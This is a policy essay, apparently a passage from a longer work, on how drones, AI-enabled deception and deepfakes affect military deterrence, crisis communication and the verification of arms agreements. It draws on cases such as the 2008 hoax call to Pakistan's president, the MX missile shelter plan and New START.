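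A mild response also makes it less risky to cause another incident. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. Governments also send drones where they would hesitate to send pilots. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) gives the example of China, which routinely flies drones near disputed islands in the East China Sea. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, they intercepted the jets without shooting them down. Lin-Greenberg therefore expects drones to produce more frequent but less intense confrontations, as reported in *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), an account of a talk about his book.

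### Machines on a border

These findings matter for NATO, which plans to rely more on machines along its border with Russia and Belarus. Ruitenberg (2026, *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’*) quotes a Latvian commander as saying "Any movement is destroyed" in the contested strip between the armies in Ukraine. Stanciuc (2026, *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank*) describes a planned network of sensors, drones and satellites to detect and strike a Russian attack early. The Russian state broadcaster Vesti, citing Defense News, says the autonomous zone is due by 2027 and will start with eight countries from Finland to Bulgaria (Колиниченко 2026, *НАТО создаст "автономную зону" у границ России*).

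Whether machines could replace soldiers in a tripwire force depends partly on which view of tripwires is right. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if it seizes territory quickly and loses 20 if the defender's allies go to war over it. Its expected result is 10 times the chance of a quick seizure minus 20 times the chance of a wider war. The figures in the table are invented.

| Force on the border | Chance of quick seizure | Chance of wider war | Attacker's expected result |
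|---|---|---|---|
| Small force of soldiers, if Schelling is right | 0.8 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Small force of soldiers, if Reiter and Poast are right | 0.8 | 0.25 | +3 |
| Equally weak force of machines | 0.8 | 0.2 | +4 |
| Strong force of machines | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1 |

If Schelling is right, replacing a few soldiers with equally weak machines makes worthwhile an attack that the soldiers would have deterred. If Reiter and Poast are right, the soldiers weren't deterring the attack, so replacing them does little harm. In either case, machines that can stop an invasion deter it without anyone having to die. The Baltic states have a lot to gain from delaying an invasion, because in a 2016 wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours.

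Even a force of strong machines would be vulnerable to small attacks. An attacker could destroy a few sensors one night and a few drones the next week, and learn each time how the defender responds. None of these losses would seem worth a war, but together they could open a gap in the defense. Lin-Greenberg thinks repeated attacks on drones could eventually provoke a stronger response, though he can't say when.

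A government could reduce this problem by letting the machines fire back on their own. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that autonomy may make a threat more credible but also makes it harder to assure an adversary that it will be safe if it holds back. An automatic reply also commits a country only to that exchange of fire, so it doesn't commit voters in Spain or Canada to a long war over Estonia.

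According to the German newspaper Bild, as quoted in Российская газета's *НАТО хочет создать автоматизированную систему наблюдения за восточной границей* (2026), NATO's leadership stresses that the automated surveillance system it wants to create on its eastern border will not replace troops and equipment. If some soldiers were kept among the machines at undisclosed locations, an attacker couldn't destroy a drone base without risking killing someone.

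A fake garrison is a poorer substitute for soldiers than real drones are. Heated tents and recorded radio traffic may deter an attacker who believes there are troops inside, as the Anzac rifles may have done for a night. But if the attacker finds out or decides to take the risk, the decoys can't fight, and they don't work as a tripwire because nobody at home will demand revenge for them.

### Can an attacker find every missile?

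Faking may be more useful in nuclear deterrence. An enemy gains little by attacking a country that can still retaliate after a surprise attack, an ability called second-strike capability. If a country could lose all its nuclear weapons in one attack, it may be tempted in a crisis to fire them before they are destroyed.

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that such disarming attacks are becoming more feasible. Countries have protected their weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, moving and hiding them, and having many. Silos protect less well against accurate missiles. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. One warhead fired at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and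 about 20 in 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, two warheads per silo would leave about two silos intact at the 2017 rate.

Even two surviving missiles could destroy cities, so an attacker needs to be nearly perfect. With two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos, the chance of destroying them all is only about 13 percent. But an attacker with missile defences might hope to intercept the few that survive. Lieber and Press think radar satellites, drones and faster data processing make hidden weapons easier to find. They note that the United States struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but at times during the Cold War it trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine at sea.

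Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that better sensors will not make nuclear forces easy to find. One reason, according to Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), is that the data may be false. Another is that an analyst needs some theory about which reports to ignore, and that theory can't come from the data alone because nobody knows which data to trust.

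The other reason comes from theoretical computer science. Many different arrangements of forces could produce the same set of sensor readings. More readings rule out some arrangements, but every reading also has to be reconciled with all the others, and in the hardest cases the work grows faster than any increase in computing power can match. A calculation that finds every launcher is useless if the launchers have moved by the time it finishes. Lin adds that this result applies to the worst cases. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and a good approximate answer takes far less computing than a perfect one.

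Geist also expects the hiding side to use AI. He imagines "fog-of-war machines" that plan and produce deception automatically. According to another review, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, they would combine fabricated images, imitation radio signals, false radar returns and physical objects designed to fool recognition software. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, suggest mixing false signals into genuine radio traffic, so that an enemy never collects a clean sample of real signals to train its software on. The hider has the advantage because it knows its own forces and can test its tricks on them in private, while the searcher has to learn from whatever it can observe.

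Decoys could make a disarming attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and 180 dummies, and an attacker has 100 missiles that always destroy what they hit. If the attacker can't tell them apart, it should expect ten launchers to survive, and its chance of destroying all 20 is less than one in a million. If better sensors let it rule out nine dummies in ten, only 38 targets remain, and it has enough missiles to hit them all. But if those sensors also mistake one launcher in twenty for a dummy, the attacker has only a 36 percent chance of identifying all 20. For a disarming attack to be attractive, the sensors would have to rule out most of the dummies and almost never dismiss a real launcher.

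### Hiding forces and faking strength

The dummy launchers in this example help deterrence because the attacker knows that there are 20 real ones but not where they are. It has no doubt that the country can retaliate, so striking first is less attractive. The country can also wait more safely in a crisis, so it has less reason to strike first itself.

The same dummies could endanger a country that had no real launchers. A rival that suspected the bluff would have a reason to test it, while one that was fooled might build more missiles of its own or attack before the force grew. The dummies would give the country no means of retaliating.

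In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans believed their country was falling behind, and the United States greatly expanded its own missile force. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, and the boast had left it further behind. Saddam Hussein took a similar risk. He told American interrogators after his capture that he had let others suspect Iraq had banned weapons because he feared Iran. Those suspicions became the main public case for the American invasion of 2003.

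A government can get most of the benefit of decoys without bluffing if it discloses how many real weapons it has and hides only their locations. Its rivals would need a way to check the number, which is one of the difficulties of arms control. Lonergan describes opacity, which she relates closely to deception, as a basic obstacle to judging an adversary's capability and intent. That obstacle is greatest when the number of real weapons is in doubt.

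### Where Geist's argument is weakest

Software that can produce false launchers might also produce a false attack. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), warns that an adversary or a third party could spoof AI early-warning systems. Such systems would also have to train on simulated data, since there are no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from. Early warning has also failed without deception. In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction.

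Suppose an alarm is 100 times as likely to sound when missiles are coming as when they aren't. In a quiet year, an officer who puts the chance of an attack at any given moment at 1 in 1,000 should be only 9 percent sure of an attack after the alarm. In a crisis, an officer who starts at 1 in 20 should be 84 percent sure. If the officer in the crisis knows that an enemy can fake the alarm, which makes it only ten times as likely to sound in a real attack, that falls to 34 percent.

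A country that knows an alarm could be fake may be slower to launch, which is dangerous mainly if it would lose its weapons by waiting. This supports Geist's view, because a country with well-hidden missiles can ignore a doubtful alarm and see whether anything lands. Horowitz similarly argues that governments that trust their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in risky ways. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation because they feel vulnerable. The worst case is a country that has exposed missiles and doesn't know that its warning system can be fooled.

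Small arsenals are also a problem for Geist's argument. Lieber and Press accept that a powerful country can still protect its nuclear weapons, and Geist accepts that today's forces could become vulnerable if nobody adapted. They disagree largely about how hard it will be to keep adapting. A rich country can afford hundreds of dummies, move them convincingly and test them against its own satellites. A poor country with a dozen launchers and few satellites can't easily check what its dummies look like from above.

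Submarines depend less on decoys than on the difficulty of searching the sea. Horowitz expects underwater drones to struggle with limited power and poor communications, and says that watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take a very large number of sensors. He adds that the risk would be greater if AI and related technologies such as batteries improved faster than most experts assumed. AI has improved faster than that. In a 2017 survey he cites, the average researcher expected machines to need about 45 years to do mathematical research, but they were doing it within ten. Batteries and underwater communications have not improved nearly as fast.

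The most serious objection is that a system that hides missile launchers can also hide tanks moving towards a border. Reiter and Poast argue that attackers are tempted by the prospect of winning before help arrives, and surprise makes that easier. Stalin insisted on secrecy before the 1950 invasion of South Korea, perhaps because he feared that a warning would bring more American troops. Deception also helped the attacking side in 1944, when the Allies led Germany to expect an invasion at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy.

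Some strategists argue that a surprise attack becomes less tempting the better each side can see the other's troops. Lin-Greenberg describes one such model, "deterrence by detection", in which drones reveal an enemy's mobilisation early enough for the defender to move its own forces. NATO's planned sensor network relies on the same idea. If Russia could fill the area behind its border with false columns, NATO would have to respond to each one or risk ignoring a real one. Responding to all would be expensive and might look to Russia like preparation for war.

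Geist and Blumenthal concede much of this. They say better deception will help attackers in some circumstances and defenders in others, and they expect a "more jittery world" in which countries spend more on vigilance and their forces tire of staying ready. Even sincere efforts to build trust would suffer, because neither side could rule out that the other was staging what it showed. Geist's case is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons, where a few surviving weapons are enough to deter and the country hiding them doesn't need to see its enemy clearly. It is much weaker for a country like Estonia, which needs to know within days whether the tanks across the border are real.

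## Can governments still read each other's intentions in a crisis?

If Estonia established that the tanks across its border were real, it would still have to work out what they were for. A government in a crisis has to judge whether an act was deliberate, who ordered it and what the other side will do next, and it may have very little time. An American intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour (Dumbacher, 2025, *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*). Neighbours may have far less warning time. After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, a Pakistani government adviser said his country's military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an Indian missile heading for an air base near Rawalpindi carried a nuclear warhead. Most crises last for days, though, which gives a government time to check what it has seen.

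### The hoax call of 2008

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were still fighting Indian commandos in Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from a man who said he was the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. The caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory tone and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against those behind the attack. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, senior staff had skipped the usual checks because of the tension, and many in the president's office concluded that India was preparing for war. The air force went on its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. One security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

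The staff had some evidence for their conclusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) quotes Pakistan's information minister as saying the call came from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry. But callers can forge the number a phone displays. Pakistan also had better evidence against the threat, because its foreign minister was in Delhi and had had a friendly phone call with the real Mukherjee that day.

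Pakistani officials phoned Washington, and Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, called Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He denied making the call, and the tension had eased by late the next evening. The impostor had also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped him.

An Indian foreign ministry official then undermined India's denial by telling the US embassy on 1 December that Mukherjee had called Zardari, according to leaked American cables reported in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. India's national security adviser contradicted her the same day, and she corrected herself two days later. The ambassador suspected that she had seen talking points prepared for a possible call and assumed the call had taken place. If she had made this mistake on the first night, Rice might have believed the hoax.

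Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant, using a mobile phone in his Karachi prison cell. If so, a prisoner put a nuclear-armed country's air force on alert for about a day without voice-cloning software. He may not have needed a good imitation, since Zardari and Mukherjee had never spoken by telephone, according to the corrected Indian account. A cloned voice would be more useful for deceiving officials who know each other well.

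### Fake orders and real missiles

In April 2024, a YouTube video showed still pictures of Chinese ships while a synthetic copy of Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s voice said he had told soldiers to "retaliate against China if necessary". Chinese and Philippine ships had been confronting each other in the South China Sea, and a large exercise with American forces was about to begin. *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025) finds that the president's communications office first denied the recording at 20:31 on 23 April, an estimated three to four days after the video appeared. The exact upload time is uncertain because the channel no longer exists.

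China is not known to have taken any military action in response. Chinese commanders could watch whether Philippine ships were behaving differently, which was better evidence of Philippine intentions than the slideshow. The slow denial would have mattered more if a Philippine or Chinese captain had been deciding whether to shoot.

Fakes were much more common when India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Some Indian news outlets ran an altered video in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Indian television channels also reported an attack by their navy on Karachi that never happened.

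Even real events were hard to interpret. On 8 May India accused Pakistan of attacking its bases with drones and missiles, and Pakistan's defence minister denied it. India said the next day that 300 to 400 drones had tried to cross at 36 places, possibly to test its air defences. On 10 May, after Indian missiles hit the base near Rawalpindi, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said nobody had scheduled one. Both statements were authentic, so checking the speakers' identities would not have told an Indian official whether Pakistan was making a nuclear threat.

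American officials called both governments, and that afternoon the two armies' heads of operations spoke on their hotline and agreed to stop fighting. There is no public evidence that a fake influenced either military's decisions. Fakes may have made it harder for the governments to compromise, because viewers who believed their side was winning easily had less reason to accept a ceasefire.

### The drones over Poland

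On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about 20 drones entered Poland during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. NATO aircraft shot down up to four. Many of the wrecks were Gerberas, the cheap drones that Russia uses as decoys over Ukraine. Poland's government had little doubt that the drones were Russian, but NATO members disagreed about Russia's intent.

Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, insisted that the drones' entry into Poland was no mistake, while President Trump said it could have been one. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on Poland. Belarus said jamming had thrown the drones off course.

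Twenty drones are very unlikely to get lost independently on the same night, but jamming or false navigation signals can push a whole group off course together, so the number is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. It is harder to explain why some flew more than 200 kilometres into Poland. Unarmed drones would be a sensible choice for testing how NATO responds, but Russia also launches them at Ukraine almost every night, so their use doesn't show whether the incursion was deliberate either.

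No public evidence has since settled whether the incursion was deliberate. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called it reckless whether or not it was intentional. Within three days the alliance announced that it would send more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members, which made sense in either case.

### The Iran war's stray drones

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, produced harder cases because several parties had similar weapons. Iran fired missiles and drones at American and Israeli bases in the region. On the night of 1 to 2 March, a drone of the Iranian Shahed type hit a hangar at the British air base at Akrotiri in Cyprus.

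The Cypriot president called the drone used to attack RAF Akrotiri, a British base in Cyprus, Iranian, while his foreign minister said it came from Lebanon, according to FDD's Long War Journal's *Cypriot, Lebanese officials blame Hezbollah for drone attacks on UK base* (2026). Both could be right, since Iran supplies drones to its allies. Middle East Eye reports that many people initially assumed Iran had launched it. Britain soon ruled that out. Four weeks after the attack, Britain knew the type of weapon but could publicly give only a best assessment that it came from "Lebanon or Iraq", according to a minister's answer of 30 March in Parallel Parliament's *RAF Akrotiri* (2026).

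On 5 March a drone hit the airport terminal in Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan that borders Iran, and another fell near a school. Two people were injured. Azerbaijan said the drones had come from Iranian territory, but Iran denied responsibility. President Ilham Aliyev demanded an apology and criminal punishment for those responsible, according to Radio Free Europe's *Aliyev Calls Iran Drone Strike In Azerbaijan's Nakhchivan Region 'Act Of Terror'*. JAMnews' *Drone attack on Azerbaijan* collected explanations from commentators. The table adds what each explanation would have meant for Azerbaijan's response.

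| Explanation | What supports it | What Azerbaijan would want to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran ordered the strike as a warning | Iran had long accused Azerbaijan of hosting Israeli intelligence | Discourage another strike, perhaps by retaliating |
| An Iranian unit acted alone | Iran had let units act without orders if they lost contact with Tehran | Press Tehran to control its forces |
| The drone went astray | Little, since it hit an airport terminal | Ask for an apology and compensation |
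| Somebody else staged the strike | The United States had a similar drone, but nobody published physical evidence | Avoid punishing Iran |

US forces first used the LUCAS, an American near-copy of Iran's Shahed drone, in combat on 28 February, according to Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Iran alerts region to US-Israel ‘deceptive, satanic’ drone plot to frame Tehran* reports that Iran's military command accused the United States and Israel of using it for false-flag attacks, though Iran had an obvious interest in blaming its enemies. The copy makes a drone's silhouette weaker evidence of who sent it, but investigators who have the wreckage can still examine its engine, electronics and serial numbers.

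On 8 March Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Aliyev by telephone that the strike had nothing to do with Iran and promised an investigation. Azerbaijan resumed cargo traffic with Iran, according to newdosh.media's *Pezeshkian promised Aliyev to investigate the drone attack*. bne IntelliNews' *Iran denies striking Turkey, Azerbaijan and Cyprus, says 'false flag'* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry was still suggesting the next day that some of the strikes on its neighbours "may have been staged". Aliyev had not received the apology he wanted, and neither side had publicly established who launched the drones. This doubt may have helped Azerbaijan step back without openly excusing an attack.

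Some attackers prefer to leave such doubt in place. In July, airstrikes hit southern Iran shortly after the US military announced the end of its own attacks. Nobody claimed them, although Israel usually claims its strikes at once, according to *Who launched the latest airstrikes against Iran?* (Gambrell, 2026). Iran's government did not directly blame anyone, but one lawmaker threatened the United Arab Emirates.

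### A leader nobody could see

Other governments also struggled to work out who in Tehran could give an order or keep a promise. Iran chose Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader in early March, after the opening strikes killed his father, and he stayed out of public view. A news anchor read his first message, according to NDTV. Trump said in March that the United States did not know "if he's dead or not", as Judd reported for CNN. Israeli officials later told Ynet that Khamenei was wounded but giving orders (*Israel rejects reports Khamenei fled Iran*).

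Written statements could not settle whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was alive. According to Al Habtoor Research Centre, they established only that someone was speaking on his behalf. AI-generated videos that seemed to show him among the mourners at his father's funeral made real footage less convincing. Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) describes a clip released in August without a date or location. Before video became easy to forge, such a clip would have been good evidence that he was alive, though an old recording could always mislead.

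Yet foreign governments kept negotiating. In June the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, saw signs that Khamenei was increasingly engaged, though only through written messages and intermediaries (Gulf News, *Trump, Rubio say supreme leader taking bigger role*). In July Iran's foreign minister said that a six-member committee had led the nuclear talks and that he had never met Khamenei (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*). The Americans could negotiate with that committee without knowing Khamenei's condition, as long as Iranian forces carried out what it agreed to.

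### Fakes and nuclear warning

Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the danger is greatest where leaders have only minutes. American and Russian forces can launch on warning, firing once they detect incoming missiles and before any land. A US president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone. When a warning comes in, officials check it against classified data, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. A deepfake among these sources could lead a president to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. AI software that interprets warning data could also report an attack that isn't happening.

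A fake video can make an alarm more convincing without fooling any sensor. The officer in the last section's example put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 before the alarm, and should have put it at only 9 percent afterwards. If fake footage of mobilising troops had raised the starting estimate to 1 in 200, the same alarm should have raised it to 33 percent.

American officials look for confirmation from ground radar as well as satellites. If the radar would detect a real attack 95 percent of the time and it detects nothing, the officer's estimate of the chance that the attack is real falls to under 3 percent. This is a strong safeguard, but the officer has to wait for it because radar detects missiles later than satellites do.

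Petrov relied partly on context when he dismissed a false alarm from the Soviet early-warning system in 1983. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, explains that the system showed only five missiles, and Petrov thought it unlikely that the United States would start a war with so few. He also knew that the system was new. If he had just watched a convincing fake of an American general announcing a limited strike, five might have seemed a plausible number.

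Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning systems. She also suggests that presidents consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or that intelligence staff get a set period to check the evidence. She argues that the United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because it could still retaliate after an attack. Current policy already lets the president wait until a weapon lands. A fake would therefore have to persuade a president both that missiles were coming and that waiting was too dangerous.

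### Has a fake ever caused escalation?

Sceptics can point out that the known fakes have achieved little. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the New York Times counted more than 110 different pro-Iranian deepfakes in two weeks of March 2026. None is publicly known to have changed a military decision. Neither the Marcos recording nor the fake surrender video of President Zelensky in 2022 led to the action it called for.

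The 2008 call is the clearest exception, because it led Pakistan to arm its patrols. In December 2016, after reading an invented story about an Israeli threat, Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the matter ended there.

In May 2017 hackers planted invented quotations from Qatar's emir on the state news agency's website. Qatar denied them quickly, but Saudi and Emirati media kept repeating them, and within two weeks those countries and others had cut ties and closed their borders to Qatar. Their quarrel with Qatar was years old, and they probably did not believe the quotations. They wanted a pretext, so authentication would not have helped.

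Leaders who wanted the truth usually had other ways to find it. Rice could call Mukherjee, China could watch Philippine ships, and Pakistan and India had a day or more to hear from third countries. But governments had hours or days to check most of these fakes, so the cases are weak evidence about the effect of a convincing fake that reaches a leader minutes before a decision. The number of cases is also small, and governments keep many near misses secret. Even if convincing fakes had circulated in 20 crises and none had led to war, the risk could be as high as 14 percent per crisis, because at that rate there would still be about a 5 percent chance of no war in 20 crises.

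### What a hotline can prove

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded and translated. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. It carried text rather than voice, which gave each side a record and time to translate. Each country encrypted its messages with tapes of random characters and supplied the matching tapes to the other through its embassy. Operators exchanged test messages every hour.

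A forger who can imitate a president's voice still cannot send messages over an encrypted hotline without the secret keys or access to a terminal. Such a link also lets leaders explain an ambiguous move at once. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline to tell the Soviets why American carrier aircraft were suddenly flying towards the fighting.

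But authentication shows only that a message came from the other side's terminal. It can't show who dictated the message, which would have been the problem with any hotline to Tehran in 2026, or whether its contents are true. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and said Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. Nobody doubted who was calling. The Western governments rejected the claim, and international inspectors invited by Ukraine found no sign of such work at the sites. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that this campaign risked a war between NATO and Russia. To show that it means what it says, a government has to do something a liar would not, such as let in inspectors or send a costly signal.

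A hotline also works only if both sides use it. India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and acknowledged it only two days later. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline. Dumbacher writes that Washington has no hotline for dialogue with Beijing, though the two governments have set up lines for their leaders and defence officials. These have been unreliable in crises. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call.

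### Acting together on doubtful information

Allies also have to convince each other, and often their publics, of what happened. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, argued in August 2026 that AI-made deception is eroding leaders' confidence in digital information. He said this weakens the country's ability to "generate that unity of effort" needed to deter or defend against an attack. He wants governments to expose hostile acts early and credibly. A former State Department official told Defense One that the United States had given up offices that tracked foreign influence campaigns, which would make such exposure harder.

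Governments can also use the fear of fakes to prepare their own denials. According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru, a Russian foreign ministry official warned in November 2026 that Western-made deepfakes of the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, could have serious consequences. The warning may be sincere, but it would also help Russia dismiss a real recording as fake.

Bradley offers an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and the cases since 2025 support only part of it. Allies disagreed about the drones over Poland and still strengthened their defences within days. They could do this without agreeing on Russia's motive, because more fighters and radars would be useful against either a deliberate test or a navigation error. Retaliation would have required much more agreement. A government that wanted to avoid retaliating could have cited the jamming, the missing warheads or Trump's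 remark as a reason to wait, without claiming that anything was fake.

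## Can arms agreements be verified when activity can be faked?

Governments have years to check compliance with an arms agreement, whereas in a crisis they may have only hours to decide whether a message is genuine. But a cheat also has years to prepare. Under most agreements, each country declares what it has and where, satellites monitor the declared sites and search for others, and inspectors visit to check the declaration. A declaration proves little by itself, because a cheat can write down anything. But it commits the cheat to details, so finding one missile in the wrong place is enough to show that the declaration is false.

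### Watching from space

The United States and the Soviet Union verified SALT I, their first agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, without inspectors. Before they signed it in May 1972, a lot of research went into ways to check compliance without entering the other side's territory, according to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The two countries settled on "national technical means", satellites and other remote sensors that a state operates itself. These were good enough because the agreements limited large things, such as missile silos, which satellites could photograph during the months they took to dig.

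Satellites are little use if the other side blinds them or hides what they are looking for. In Article V of the agreement on missile launchers, which appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, the United States and the Soviet Union therefore promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. They did not have to change their existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could keep it. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, also restricted the encryption of data that missiles transmit during test flights.

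The agreements banned concealment only when it kept the other side from checking the limits. Missile submarines are useful because they are hard to find, and SALT I limited how many each side could have but not where they could go. They could hide at sea without violating the agreement because satellites could be used to count them in port.

### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

In the late 1970s American officials expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough to destroy missiles in American silos. The Carter administration planned a new missile, the MX, that the air force would move among shelters in Nevada and Utah. *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, describes a force of 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, spaced more than a mile apart on average.

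The 200 MX missiles could carry ten warheads each, or 2,000 in all. Soviet planners who didn't know which shelters held missiles would have to target every shelter, using at least 4,600 warheads to destroy 2,000. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), the aim was to make this obvious to Soviet leaders and so deter an attack. If they found out which shelters held missiles, they would need only 200 accurate warheads to destroy the force.

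The air force planned to use simulators to keep the missile locations secret. A transporter about 200 feet long would carry either a missile on its launcher or a simulator of the same weight, so that an observer could not tell which shelter had received the missile. Engineers still had to remove other differences between the two loads that a sensor might detect. The public could go up to the fence around each shelter, so the air force also considered asking for a law making it a felony to use sensing devices there.

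These precautions made the missiles harder to count. A simulator that could fool a spy beside the road could also fool a satellite, and the United States might then secretly put a second missile in every cluster, adding 2,000 warheads. To guard against this, the designers let the Soviet Union count the missiles before they were hidden.

| What the Americans would do | What Soviet satellites could check |
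|---|---|
| Assemble missiles and launchers at one separate site, in the open | How many missiles left for the shelters |
| Move them only on specially strengthened roads | That no missile went anywhere else |
| Remove a barrier to let a missile into its cluster, then replace it | That nobody had delivered another one, because moving the barrier would leave a visible mark |
| At least once a year, dig away five feet of earth and uncover two ports in each shelter's roof | Which shelters were empty |

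Opening all the ports in a cluster would reveal which shelter held the missile, but only until crews covered the ports again and the transporter made another round. If the air force opened one cluster at a time, it would expose one missile in 200 at any moment.

The barriers and ports would have cost about $1 billion, out of roughly $34 billion for the whole system. GAO thought the ports were probably unnecessary, because controlled assembly and delivery should already prevent anyone from adding missiles unnoticed. Some features went beyond what the treaty required, because Washington hoped the Soviet Union would make its own mobile missiles as easy to check. Sevin (2019), in *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, recalls that the ports complicated the design and may have weakened the shelters. The designers included the ports because they assumed Moscow would never agree to on-site inspections.

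Nobody found out whether the plan could have achieved both aims. Ronald Reagan cancelled the shelters after he took office in 1981, partly because of doubts that the locations would stay secret, and the air force eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos. The method also could not have counted a missile that came from a secret factory and reached the shelters by another route. The special roads would have reduced that risk, because the vehicle that moved missiles within a cluster weighed about 1.6 million pounds when loaded and could hardly have used an ordinary road. Many of today's mobile missiles travel on trucks that can use ordinary roads, so watching one route would not be enough to count them.

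### Numbered missiles

Inspections later served much of the same purpose as the view ports. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Missiles that were not deployed had to stay at specified facilities and carry "unique identifiers", so that neither side would suspect the other of hiding a stock of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

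Giving each missile its own number lets inspectors learn much more from a small discovery. Suppose a country declares 100 missiles and secretly keeps ten more. Without numbers, it could let inspectors see any of the 110 and pass every visit, as long as no base held more than its declared total. If each missile's number has to match the list for its base, finding any one of the ten would expose the cheating. The country could copy a declared missile's number onto a secret one, but inspectors might then find the same number in two places.

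Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia promised to respect the treaty's main limits but stopped supplying data about its forces, and the United States took countermeasures. For the treaty's last three years, each side had to rely mainly on its own satellites and intelligence.

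New START expired in February 2026, ending its bans on interference and concealment. President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits, and the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations on a successor had begun by December. It recommends that the five main nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles.

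Satellites would be poor at checking a promise not to put warheads back on missiles, because they can count silos but cannot see how many warheads each missile carries. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000) compares ways to monitor the silo's door instead. A crew has to open the silo to add warheads, so a door that has stayed shut is good evidence that nobody has added any. A door sensor is easier to fake than an inspector's visit, because software could replay the signal of a closed door, so the sensor would have to be in a sealed box and authenticate its data.

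### How many visits are enough?

Inspectors can rarely go everywhere, so they choose sites at random. Suppose 5 of 100 declared sites hide a violation and inspectors visit 20. The first violation escapes if it is at one of the 80 sites they don't visit, which has a probability of 80/100. If it does, the second escapes with a probability of 79/99, since 79 of the other 99 sites are also unvisited. The chance that all five escape is

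80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

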